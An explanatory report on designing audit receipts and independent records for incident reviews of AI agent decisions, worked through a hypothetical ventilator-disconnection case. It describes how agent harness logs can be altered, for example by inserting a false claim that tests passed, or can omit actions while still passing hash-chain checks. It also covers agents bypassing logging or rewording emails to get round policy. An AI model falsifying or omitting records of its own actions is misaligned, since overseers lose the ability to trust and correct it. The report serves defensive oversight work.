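# Audit receipts and reconstructable evidence for reviewing incidents that involve AI decisions

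## What an incident review needs from its records

In an incident review, people establish what went wrong and why, and decide what to change. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long based such reviews on detailed records of accidents and near misses. A growing share of incidents now involves an AI-mediated decision, meaning a decision or action that an AI system makes, recommends, routes or carries out, alone or with people. An audit receipt is a structured record of a single event, made at the time for use in reviewing such decisions. It names its writer (the system or party that created it), and someone who was not there can check it later.

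Cribl's *AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, describes the usual routine after a technical failure as setting out a timeline, finding the root cause, measuring the impact and making fixes. This routine assumes that something broke, but an AI system can produce a wrong outcome even when the servers are healthy and the software runs as designed. The OECD's definition of an AI incident allows for this by including harm that results directly or indirectly from an AI system's use as well as its malfunction. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from that definition and conclude that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about the tools it used.

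An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or changing a database. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log. The agent's decision is normally one step in a workflow, a series of steps by software and people. A handoff is the transfer of a case from the agent to a person or another agent. In Alibaba's customer service, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), some handoffs begin when a monitoring algorithm detects a frustrated or sceptical customer, and others when a human worker steps in first.

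Context is the information a model or person has in front of them when they decide. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a payment or a delivered email.

### The disconnection case

In a hypothetical case, a customer in arrears tells an electricity supplier's AI agent at 14:02:07 on 3 March 2026 that someone at home depends on a powered ventilator. Under the supplier's policy H-2, version 4, the case must go to a person and disconnection must stop. The customer's electricity goes off at 09:15 the next day.

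Nobody disputes any of that. The review has to account for the nineteen hours in between, and it has three questions to answer:

- Did a handoff fire? The agent may never have started one, or may have started one that failed on the way.
- Who received what context? A person may have taken the case and seen the arrears, with no mention of a ventilator.
- Did the workflow stop? Someone may have read everything and ordered a stop while a disconnection order already waiting in another system ran on.

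A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others. Together, the answers supply the facts for the broader questions that *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts at the centre of an audit: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance with H-2 depends on the handoff and the stop. Responsibility depends largely on the context, because an employee who never saw the word "ventilator" is in a different position from one who read it and closed the case.

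### Why the answers are hard to get later

A review can start long after an incident, by which time many records may have disappeared. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and that the agency concerned heard about it twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

An agent's context tends to be the first evidence lost. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) defines context as all the tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) available to the model. The harness typically assembles them for each call from standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool results. The assembled context is lost when the call ends unless someone has arranged to keep it. The paper focuses mainly on attacks, and recommends storing the full context in a tamper-proof format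 because manipulated context may exist only briefly before or during the run. Missing context also hampers reviews of incidents that involved no attack.

Long-running agents also lose context through compaction, in which a summary replaces context that has grown too large. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real user sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than instructions about what to build. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) measured how well safety rules survived when the prompt explicitly asked the model, Sonnet 4.6, to keep them. Recall was 53% after one round of compaction and 10% by the fifth. The paper's opening example is a patient's penicillin allergy, one line among dozens of other facts.

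If a customer mentions a ventilator once and a summary drops it, every later step of the workflow runs without that information. A reviewer who reads only the original conversation will wrongly think the agent still had it during those steps.

Models and prompts change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line about brevity that the company added to its coding agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) on 16 April 2026. The company removed the line on 20 April, after a test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anyone who checked the prompt in May to see what instructions the agent had on 18 April would have missed that line.

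From 26 March to 10 April, a separate bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. A company that buys its agent from a vendor will usually have less information than those engineers had.

Running the agent again on the same case may not reproduce the original result. Ezell and colleagues point out that a rerun requires the complete inputs, the same model version and the same runtime environment, so it may be impossible if context has been lost or the model has been updated. Even when all of these are available, the result can differ. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of one coding model at temperature 0, which should remove deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, and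 found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which repeated 50 tasks, results varied for 18% of the tasks with the most consistent model and 46% with the least consistent.

Replaying a request to a hosted model may not reproduce the original output, partly because of how providers run their models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result, and on shared servers that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed replays exactly. For hosted models, the paper's method records the original outputs and reports how often replays match them.

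Those percentages do not transfer to the supplier's agent, because benchmark tasks are very different from a customer's call about arrears. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) comes closer, with six models run ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them) and ran at a temperature of 1.0, which permits more variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, which are the details the agent passes to each tool. The final wording matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

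Yagubyan found that the variation in arguments did not predict whether the task succeeded, but it matters for a review. A rerun of the disconnection case might well call the handoff tool again but attach a different note, and whether anyone learned about the ventilator depends on that note. Reruns are useful for finding out what an agent tends to do, but cannot establish what it did on 3 March.

### Logs, traces, receipts and evidence

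Most organisations that run agents already hold plenty of data about them. The trouble is that they mostly collected it for other purposes.

Programmers have their software write debugging logs to help them find faults. They add and delete log lines as needed, and often nobody else can read the result. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a security team that tries to use these logs as an audit record finds unstructured, incomplete entries in separate streams, with no guarantee that they are unaltered.

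A monitoring trace links separate logs and measurements into one chronological account, as *Traccia* (2026) explains, so that an operator can follow a request through all the components that touched it. Reviewers should ask for traces. But operators mostly want to see slow and failing steps, and Nian and colleagues note that retries, approvals and handoffs are often missing from such records or only weakly represented. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that traces help to reconstruct an execution but do not settle questions of authority. Even with better coverage, a trace might show that an approval step ran but not whether the person behind it had the power to approve.

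An audit receipt is narrower than either. It covers one event that someone decided in advance would matter, and it names its writer, so a later reader knows who made the statement. It should also separate different kinds of statement. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes distinguishing an action that someone observed, a preference that someone supplied to the agent, an inference by the agent, and an outcome that the customer confirmed. In the disconnection case, the customer's words about the ventilator should be kept separate from any label the agent attached, such as "medically vulnerable household". That label would be an inference, and repeating it through five systems would add no evidence for it.

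Any of these three record formats can be evidence once someone compares it with a specific claim and can say how far to trust it. A stray debugging line with a reliable timestamp might settle a case that a well-formed receipt for the wrong event could not. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes what an agent could do, which a configuration can show, from what it did, which only a record of the run shows. Neither the text of H-2 nor a settings page with the handoff rule switched on is therefore evidence that a handoff took place.

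*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against having the supplier log everything. An exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to a user and inaccessible to the person harmed, and it may have no connection to any body that could order a remedy. What counts as enough evidence depends on the forum that will use it, which is a reason to choose what to keep based on the questions the review will ask.

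Without suitable records, reviewers have to rely on whatever other evidence is available. Staff can describe what they remember, but they already know how the case ended, and someone who handled dozens of accounts that afternoon may not know which one mentioned a ventilator. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people and agents may leave several incompatible versions of the same incident.

An agent's explanation of an incident is less reliable than it seems, because it is a new output generated from whatever context the agent has when asked. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning the agent wrote during the original run may not match what produced the action. The harness's log depends on what the harness reports, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be wrong while every integrity check still passes. A vendor's screenshot shows only the fields that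 one display included on the day it was captured, and a reviewer cannot search it or join it to other data.

### Auditability in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

In 2024 the case for keeping such records was still tentative. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assessed activity logs alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring as ways to see what agents do, and they stopped short of calling for immediate adoption. Two years later auditability has become one of ten principles for managing agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that came out of an international scientific meeting in Singapore in May. The principle appears in a companion report on agents. It holds that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards, and it divides the work:

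- Agent developers build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans that the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information. Developers also provide an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf.
- Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, fit the logging to their own setting, protect the logs and make tampering evident. They also use monitoring and alerts on the data to support incident response.
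- Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the audit trail coherent across agents and across organisational boundaries.

The electricity supplier is a deployer in this scheme, and if it also runs the orchestration layer, it takes on the duty covering handoffs too. That duty matters more than it may seem, because a case is most likely to drop out of the records when it passes from one system or organisation to another.

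None of this is binding, since the Consensus is a research agenda and the companion report calls its own findings exploratory. The principle also lists only general kinds of data to capture, so each organisation has to work out which record would show that a warning about one household's ventilator reached a person in time.

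## Fixing in advance the claims that the records must settle

Before choosing that record, the supplier has to state exactly what it should establish. Most statements that organisations make about their agents are too loose for this. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that declares "a person approves every external email". Anyone checking this against the firm's logs would have to ask what counts as approval, whether one approval can cover ten emails, which months the statement applies to and whose log to believe. People who answer those questions after reading the logs can pick the answers that suit them.

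### Four elements and three verdicts

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which reviewers must be able to obtain from named writers
- a decision rule, which determines the verdict that follows from the evidence.

"Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log. The claimant has to fix all four elements before anyone reaches a verdict.

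The approach comes from assurance engagements, in which an accountant or other practitioner examines an organisation's statement and reports on how far others can rely on it. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for engagements other than audits of past financial accounts, sets conditions that practitioners must check before accepting the work. The criteria must be suitable, which includes being relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the practitioner must expect to get the evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' adaptation, the policy and version are the criteria, and the actions and period are the subject matter.

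If the conditions are missing and nobody can fix them, the practitioner normally has to turn the engagement down. An incident reviewer rarely has that option, because the harm has already happened and people want an explanation. The review therefore needs a way to report that the records cannot settle a question. For a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy, the three possible verdicts are:

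- Contradicted: the required records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- Undecidable: neither of the above. The reviewers name the record that is missing.

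Earlier work on hospital privacy used something like the third verdict. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) treated each elementary condition in a policy as true, false or unknown given the current log. Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest, in effect a list of what to look for next, which people can check when more information arrives.

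Even the best log leaves some conditions unknown. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has 84 clauses on transmitting information, and Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every condition in only 17 of them. Other clauses depend on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious. Policy H-2 could raise the same difficulty. A log can preserve a customer's remark that her husband uses a breathing machine at night, but someone has to judge whether that means he depends on a powered ventilator.

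### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues work through the email claim with constructed records. The firm's agent can read one folder of documents, summarise it and send emails. Under policy P-7, version 3, every email that carries an attachment to an outside address needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short value computed from the file, which changes if the file does). A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, and may approve several documents for one recipient at once.

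The loose statement then becomes the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3. This is narrower than what the firm said, since it leaves out emails without attachments and allows approval in batches. Anyone concerned about emails without attachments can now see that the claim does not cover them.

The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. The paper then varies which evidence the reviewers have.

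In State A, they have only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, and it lets the agent email any domain even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. The firm might want to restrict that permission, but a configuration doesn't record emails, so the March claim is undecidable.

State B concerns an email of 4 March, labelled tx-19. The agent's log includes a reference to a grant. At 10:02:11 the authorization server logged that a user, Alvarez, had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. Four seconds later the gateway logged the delivery with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email met P-7, but the claim about March stays open until reviewers have matched every other delivery to a grant.

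In State C, email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email. Sending the email therefore violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may well have meant to send it, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, and a click in the agent's own interface does not meet that requirement.

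For tx-31, in State D, the agent's log again records no grant. The entry also lacks the correlation identifier, which would let reviewers match it to records in other systems, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The lost log may have contained an approval for this email, or nobody may have approved it, so the verdict is undecidable rather than a violation. The lost log is a record-keeping failure to report separately.

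The agent's log entries for tx-23 and tx-31 look much alike. The verdicts differ because the server's log was complete in one case and had a gap in the other.

### One exception against full coverage

A single violation disproves a claim about every email. Zhao and colleagues prove this in a simple model, which assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their own log but never invent any. It also assumes that independent systems accurately record what passes through them, and that nobody on the agent's side can alter those records. If the records show an email within the claim's scope, and a complete grant log holds no grant for it, the claim is false in every possible history that fits those records. Reviewers could stop there even if they had lost the rest of the March records.

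The assumption that an agent's log never contains invented actions is generous. It matters less for tx-23, because the gateway logged the delivery too.

Support is much harder to reach. Ten thousand emails with valid grants do not establish the claim if another email could have gone unrecorded. The agent's log alone cannot rule that out, since it may omit the email that broke the rule. In the paper's State E, the gateway shows an email that is missing from the agent's log, and the records do not establish who sent it.

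Poor records can hurt both sides of a dispute. The organisation can never clear itself, and a customer who believes that no handoff took place cannot prove it if the log that should contain the handoff has a gap. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence, and whether missing evidence should ever count as a violation. They have not tested their method, but suggest doing so by planting known violations and then deleting records.

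### What one missing field does

A verdict on a month of emails rests on verdicts about individual ones. Nian and colleagues set out what it takes to judge a single action, in five dimensions:

- Action recoverability: what happened? If a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query, reviewers know there was an action and cannot reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage: in what context did it happen? Suppose a policy check blocked an email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second attempt. With only the final sending on record, nobody can tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the policy.
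- Policy checkability: can reviewers decide from the record whether the action complied?
- Responsibility attribution: who or what was responsible? If one agent delegates to another, a log that shows only the second agent's action hides where the task came from.
- Evidence integrity: can reviewers trust that nobody has changed the record?

The paper gives metrics for each of these five, and a system can do well on four and fail the fifth. Policy checkability has the most immediate consequences for someone designing records. Nian and colleagues apply it to structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement that a user approve a certain tool before it is used.

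Let F be the set of fields needed to check a policy, and R the set of all fields that reviewers can recover from the steps relevant to the policy. The policy is decidable only if F ⊆ R. If a needed field is missing from every relevant step, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

Suppose a rule says the agent may order a disconnection only after an employee has approved it. The log covers a million tool calls and records each tool's name, arguments, result and time, but it has no field for approvals. Reviewers could list every disconnection the agent ordered and when, but could not tell whether anyone had approved them. Nor could they check rules on who may approve or how long an approval lasts. Adding the field after an incident would help only with later cases.

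A record that has no field for approvals differs from one whose approval field is empty. In State C, the absence of a grant counted as a violation because the server had a place to record grants and its log was complete. Having the software write "no approval" each time is safer than leaving the field blank, since a blank could also mean that the logging failed.

Nian and colleagues admit that their proposition is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidability, which is stricter than it needs to be for finding violations. Suppose a rule requires both an approval and a notice to the customer for a disconnection. A missing approval field prevents reviewers from finding that the disconnection complied, but they can still find that it broke the rule if the record establishes that nobody sent the notice.

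A record can have the right fields without having anything useful in them. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 defective copies of three synthetic decision records, each with one defect, and ran a schema check on them to test whether they had the required structure. The check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were blank.

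Brandes wrote the schema, the records and the defects, so these figures do not measure how often real records fail. But the checks' limits apply to real records too. A further check can catch blank fields, but no automatic check of this kind can tell a specific answer from a stock phrase. If the supplier's handoff record gives the reason as "escalated under policy", it will pass, and a reviewer will learn nothing about a ventilator. A false record can also pass every check, so reviewers need to test it against evidence from outside the record.

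### The disconnection case as three claims

The table restates the three questions from the disconnection case as claims. Each concerns policy H-2, version 4, and the period from 14:02:07 on 3 March to 09:15 on 4 March 2026. The last column gives the most important part of the decision rule.

| Question | Claim | Record needed, and its writer | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a handoff fire? | The agent transferred the case to an employee, who accepted it before 09:15. | A log of cases arriving and being accepted, written by the case system that staff use | The log is complete for the period and contains no acceptance of this case |
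| Who received what context? | The employee who decided the case had the customer's statement about the ventilator on screen at the time. | A context snapshot (a stored copy of exactly what the employee had on screen), written by the case system | The snapshot is complete and the statement is not in it |
| Did the workflow stop? | A stop reached the system that holds disconnection orders, and that system cancelled the order before 09:15. | A log of orders, stops and cancellations, written by the order system, and a switching record, written by the meter | Either record shows that the order ran |

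The wording of the claims settles some arguments ahead of time. If the agent's log shows that it called the handoff tool, the supplier may count that as a handoff. But H-2 requires the case to go to a person, so the claim is met only if an employee accepted the case. The context claim applies only if someone took the case. The snapshot cannot show that this employee read or understood the statement.

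The loss of power does not by itself contradict the claim about the stop, because a network fault can also cut off a household, in which case the supplier might have cancelled its order correctly. The meter's switching record can show whether the order or a fault cut the power. If the order did run, the supplier broke H-2 whatever the answers to the other questions, but those answers help to show where the failure occurred.

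These claims cover one household, but the supplier's management will probably also ask whether the agent handed over every H-2 case that month. That is much harder to show, because the agent's log may list only the cases in which it recognised a medical need. To find any it missed, reviewers would have to search the original conversations, preferably in a copy kept by the telephone or chat platform.

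The supplier can write all of this as a template on the day H-2 takes effect, leaving gaps for the household and the times, and check then whether it could obtain the records. Writing the template early also guards against hindsight. Brandes draws on US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it gives later. A decision rule that someone drafts after seeing the logs deserves similar suspicion.

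### Which decisions get the full record

Keeping snapshots and independent records of everything an agent does would be expensive and require storing a great deal of personal information. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, therefore keeps more detailed records of riskier operations. Ordinary traces and results may be enough for low-risk operations. High-risk ones may need hashes of the complete inputs and outputs, the policy version, references to the context, records of who delegated what, and tamper-evident storage.

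Reversibility is one of several ways to decide what counts as high-risk. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) lets agents look things up and write summaries without approval, but requires a named person's approval and a recorded justification for actions that are severe, hard to reverse or likely to affect customers, or that have binding regulatory effect. Regulation can also determine what is high-risk. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), US credit law means that the audit trail for any agent action affecting a credit outcome must let the lender reconstruct the principal reasons in a form it can disclose to the consumer. If several agents contribute to the decision, that requires records of the messages between them.

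A disconnection belongs in the high-risk group because the supplier cannot undo the harm to someone whose ventilator stopped, even if it switches the electricity back on within minutes.

In the cybersecurity design, the main agent assigns each action to a tier. If the supplier did this, an agent that overlooked the ventilator would file the case as routine arrears, and the case that went wrong would have the least detailed record. It would be safer to keep a full record of every case that could end in disconnection, however the agent classifies it.

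The most serious objection to selecting in this way is that people choose records for the incidents they expect. In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Safety Recommendation* (1995) explains that past accidents had shaped the list of data that flight recorders had to store. Many of those accidents involved wind shear, runway overruns or flying into terrain, so the list favoured airspeed and altitude over the positions of the controls. Then two Boeing 737s rolled and dived into the ground, at Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994. Their recorders stored five and eleven kinds of data respectively, but neither stored the rudder's position. When the NTSB issued the recommendation, it had not determined the cause of either crash.

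It also investigated 12 incidents in which 737s had rolled abnormally or their rudders had moved abnormally, but had little evidence beyond what the crews remembered. By contrast, when an ATR-72 whose recorder stored 98 kinds of data crashed in October 1994, investigators identified the key events within hours of receiving the recorder.

*Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), issued by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required most transport aircraft to record all the data that airlines could collect cost-effectively. One manufacturer objected that the list of required data seemed designed around a single type of aircraft with a small number of accidents. The FAA replied that the data concerned functions common to all aircraft and could help with a wide range of accidents.

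This counts against strictly following Zhao and colleagues' advice that the independent record should contain only the fields the decision rule needs. Their advice is meant to protect privacy, which is not a concern with an airliner's rudder. A supplier that stored only what H-2 calls for would be poorly prepared if the next incident involved, say, a translation error. The cybersecurity design offers a compromise. Its tiers determine what approval an action needs, but the system logs every prompt, tool call and human decision at every tier. A basic record of everything would at least show reviewers where to start looking.

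Another answer is to record everything briefly and decide later what to keep. Monitoring systems commonly pick a random sample of requests to record as the requests start, and Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, samples 0.1% by default. At that rate, the call about the ventilator would have had a one in a thousand chance of being recorded. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that instead holds detailed data on every request in each computer's memory and sends it to permanent storage only if an event such as an error or a long delay occurs.

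Their system needs to hold data for only tens of seconds, because technical faults usually show up quickly. In the disconnection case, the harm came nineteen hours after the call, and the supplier's servers may have been running perfectly throughout. The supplier would have to hold the data for weeks and store it permanently if it received a complaint or an urgent request for reconnection. Even a month would have been too short in the Australian case, because the agency heard about the intrusion into its portal much later than that.

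## Choosing who writes the records

In the disconnection case, none of the three claims relies on a record written by the agent or its harness. If a harness is faulty, a longer log from it mostly adds more faulty records. Financial auditors follow a similar principle. Under *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, and evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it.

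For an agent, the equivalent is an independent record, meaning a record of the same event by a writer that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.

### A gap in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security company, was testing a product against the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When Copilot summarises a file for someone, the log should show that Copilot opened the file, but sometimes it didn't. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, anyone could cause this by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a slightly narrower gap, in which the audit event failed to capture the file's name, but the difference hardly matters to someone trying to find out who had read a file.

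Korman found the problem by accident, and another researcher had disclosed it a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers.

Those customers could not have found the gap by reading the log more carefully or keeping it longer. They also had no ordinary file-access entry to compare it with, because Microsoft designed the system to log a read through Copilot only as a Copilot interaction.

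### The Hearsay benchmark

Dai and colleagues measured how far someone who did not observe a run can check the log the harness wrote. Their benchmark, Hearsay, runs five harnesses for coding agents on fourteen programming tasks. Eight of the tasks recreate types of failure from real production incidents, and six come from a public benchmark. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 and did another 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

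They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None had one; thirteen had nothing like it, and three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model read the code and had to quote it for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. All sixteen are open source and most are coding tools, so a commercial customer-service platform might do better, though a buyer would have to ask the vendor to find out.

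Many organisations protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so that later changes can be detected. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and then made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph stating that the agent had rerun the tests and that all of them had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because the check shows only that nobody has changed the entries since aider wrote them.

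Records can also go wrong without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once or included an unsupported argument, the harness rejected the reply and requested another, without saving the reply or the rejection. The records of 19 of its 28 runs omitted tool calls that the model had made, 37 of 412 in total. Across all the harnesses in the study, 33 of the 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

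The calls that SWE-agent refused can still matter to a review, even though it never carried them out. If the supplier's agent had tried to hand over the ventilator case and update the customer's account in a single reply, and the harness had discarded both calls, it would look from the log as if the agent had never tried to hand the case over.

Three models read the records, and panels of people repeated several of the tests. The models were good at explaining what had gone wrong. They named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at noticing that someone had altered a record:

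| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers refined these alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered record, even with both versions side by side. Clumsier changes would probably be easier to spot.

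The models also overrated their evidence. The share of their citations that they classed as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share under the researchers' rule, often because they counted the agent's own statements as support. A supplier that asks a model to read its logs after an incident can expect a plausible explanation of the failure, but little warning if the logs are wrong.

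An outside ledger worked much better. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers placed separate logging at both points. One part logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged the programs that started and the files that changed. A program then compared this ledger with the harness's record. In the GPT-5.5 runs, using rules the team had fixed beforehand, the program reported 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The team later ran the remaining two harnesses under the same rules, and the program reported 52 of 56 alterations and flagged none of the 56 unaltered records.

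The logging delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

The supplier is unlikely to catch 64 out of 66. Hearsay's tasks lasted seven minutes at most, one team ran everything, and a program could match most of the text word for word. A customer's case may last days and pass through several people, and one system may hold a recording of a call while another holds a typed summary. The hash-chain result carries over more easily, because it does not depend on the task.

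### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao and colleagues explain in general terms why a protected log is not enough. In State E of their email case, the firm supplies a signed, hash-chained log from its agent, and the log passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the email, but reviewers don't know who sent it, so they cannot say that the agent violated P-7. They could have determined whether the agent sent the email if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

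Without the gateway, reviewers would have had only the agent's own log and could not have told whether it was complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs them. In a second case, it sends the same two emails and a third without a grant, but leaves the third out of its log. The logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. The only safe verdict on whether every email had a valid grant is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent had sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it had not.

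Zhao and colleagues draw two conclusions from this, which they prove within their model:

- Coverage: if a forbidden action could always have taken place without changing any independent record, no sound method can ever find that every action complied.
- Completeness: signing the agent's log, chaining its entries or lodging a hash of it with an outsider does not change this. An action that the agent never logged leaves all of these protections intact.

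A vendor that advertises tamper-proof logs is offering integrity at best. Protecting a log from tampering does not ensure that it is complete, meaning that it contains every event of the relevant kind. If the agent's log is the supplier's only record of handoffs, the supplier cannot support a claim that every H-2 case in March went to a person, however well it protects that log.

Such a claim needs an independent record, but that may not be enough, because an agent might also be able to bypass the gateway. The agent's own log is still worth keeping because it is often the only record of what the agent tried and failed to do, and because an entry that counts against the team that wrote it is hard to dismiss.

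### Candidates for the independent writer

In most organisations, AI agents already act through systems that keep their own logs, so the organisation does not need to build an independent record writer from scratch.

| Writer | What it can record | What it cannot see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or mail gateway, which passes on the agent's calls or emails | Each call or email, its recipient and contents, and whether delivery succeeded | Anything that goes by another route, and why the agent sent it | Sending all traffic through it, and storing more personal data |
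| Authorisation server | Which account approved which action, and when | Whether the action took place, and what the approver understood | Staff have to approve actions there instead of in the agent's chat window |
| Ticketing system, such as the supplier's case system | When a case arrived, who accepted it and who closed it | Cases that never arrived, and anything the customer said that the ticket leaves out | Often low if staff already use it, apart from linking tickets to the agent's log |
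| Workflow engine, which runs the steps of a process | Which steps started, finished, failed or stopped | Work outside the process, and whether another system obeyed an order | High if the organisation has to move an existing process into it |
| Model provider's stored copy | What the harness sent to the model, and the reply | What the tools and the staff did | The provider holds customer data for longer, and may delete it before a review |

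A workflow engine is independent if it is separate from the agent framework and another team runs it. Some agent frameworks include their own workflow engine, and its log is then part of the harness's own records, so a system's name is not enough to show that it is independent.

How independent the record's writer needs to be depends on the dispute. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a gateway counts as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when the firm is investigating its own agent, but a customer in dispute with the supplier might want evidence from outside the supplier, such as a phone company's call record.

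Even an outside record can be altered before it reaches the reviewers. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out how the company received and stored it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed the information, or test the controls meant to prevent changes. The same checks make sense if the agent's team exports the gateway log for a review, though it would be simpler for the reviewers to export it themselves.

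The model provider's copy has the advantage that the organisation running the agent cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their ledger exactly. But for the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls.

These copies also expire. OpenAI keeps data from its Responses API for 30 days by default, and generally keeps no retrievable copy from its chat completions interface. Customers with Zero Data Retention, a privacy option, cannot have responses stored even if they request it. If the supplier's agent had used the Responses API with the default setting, OpenAI might have deleted the copy of the 3 March calls by early April, before a complaint reached the right department.

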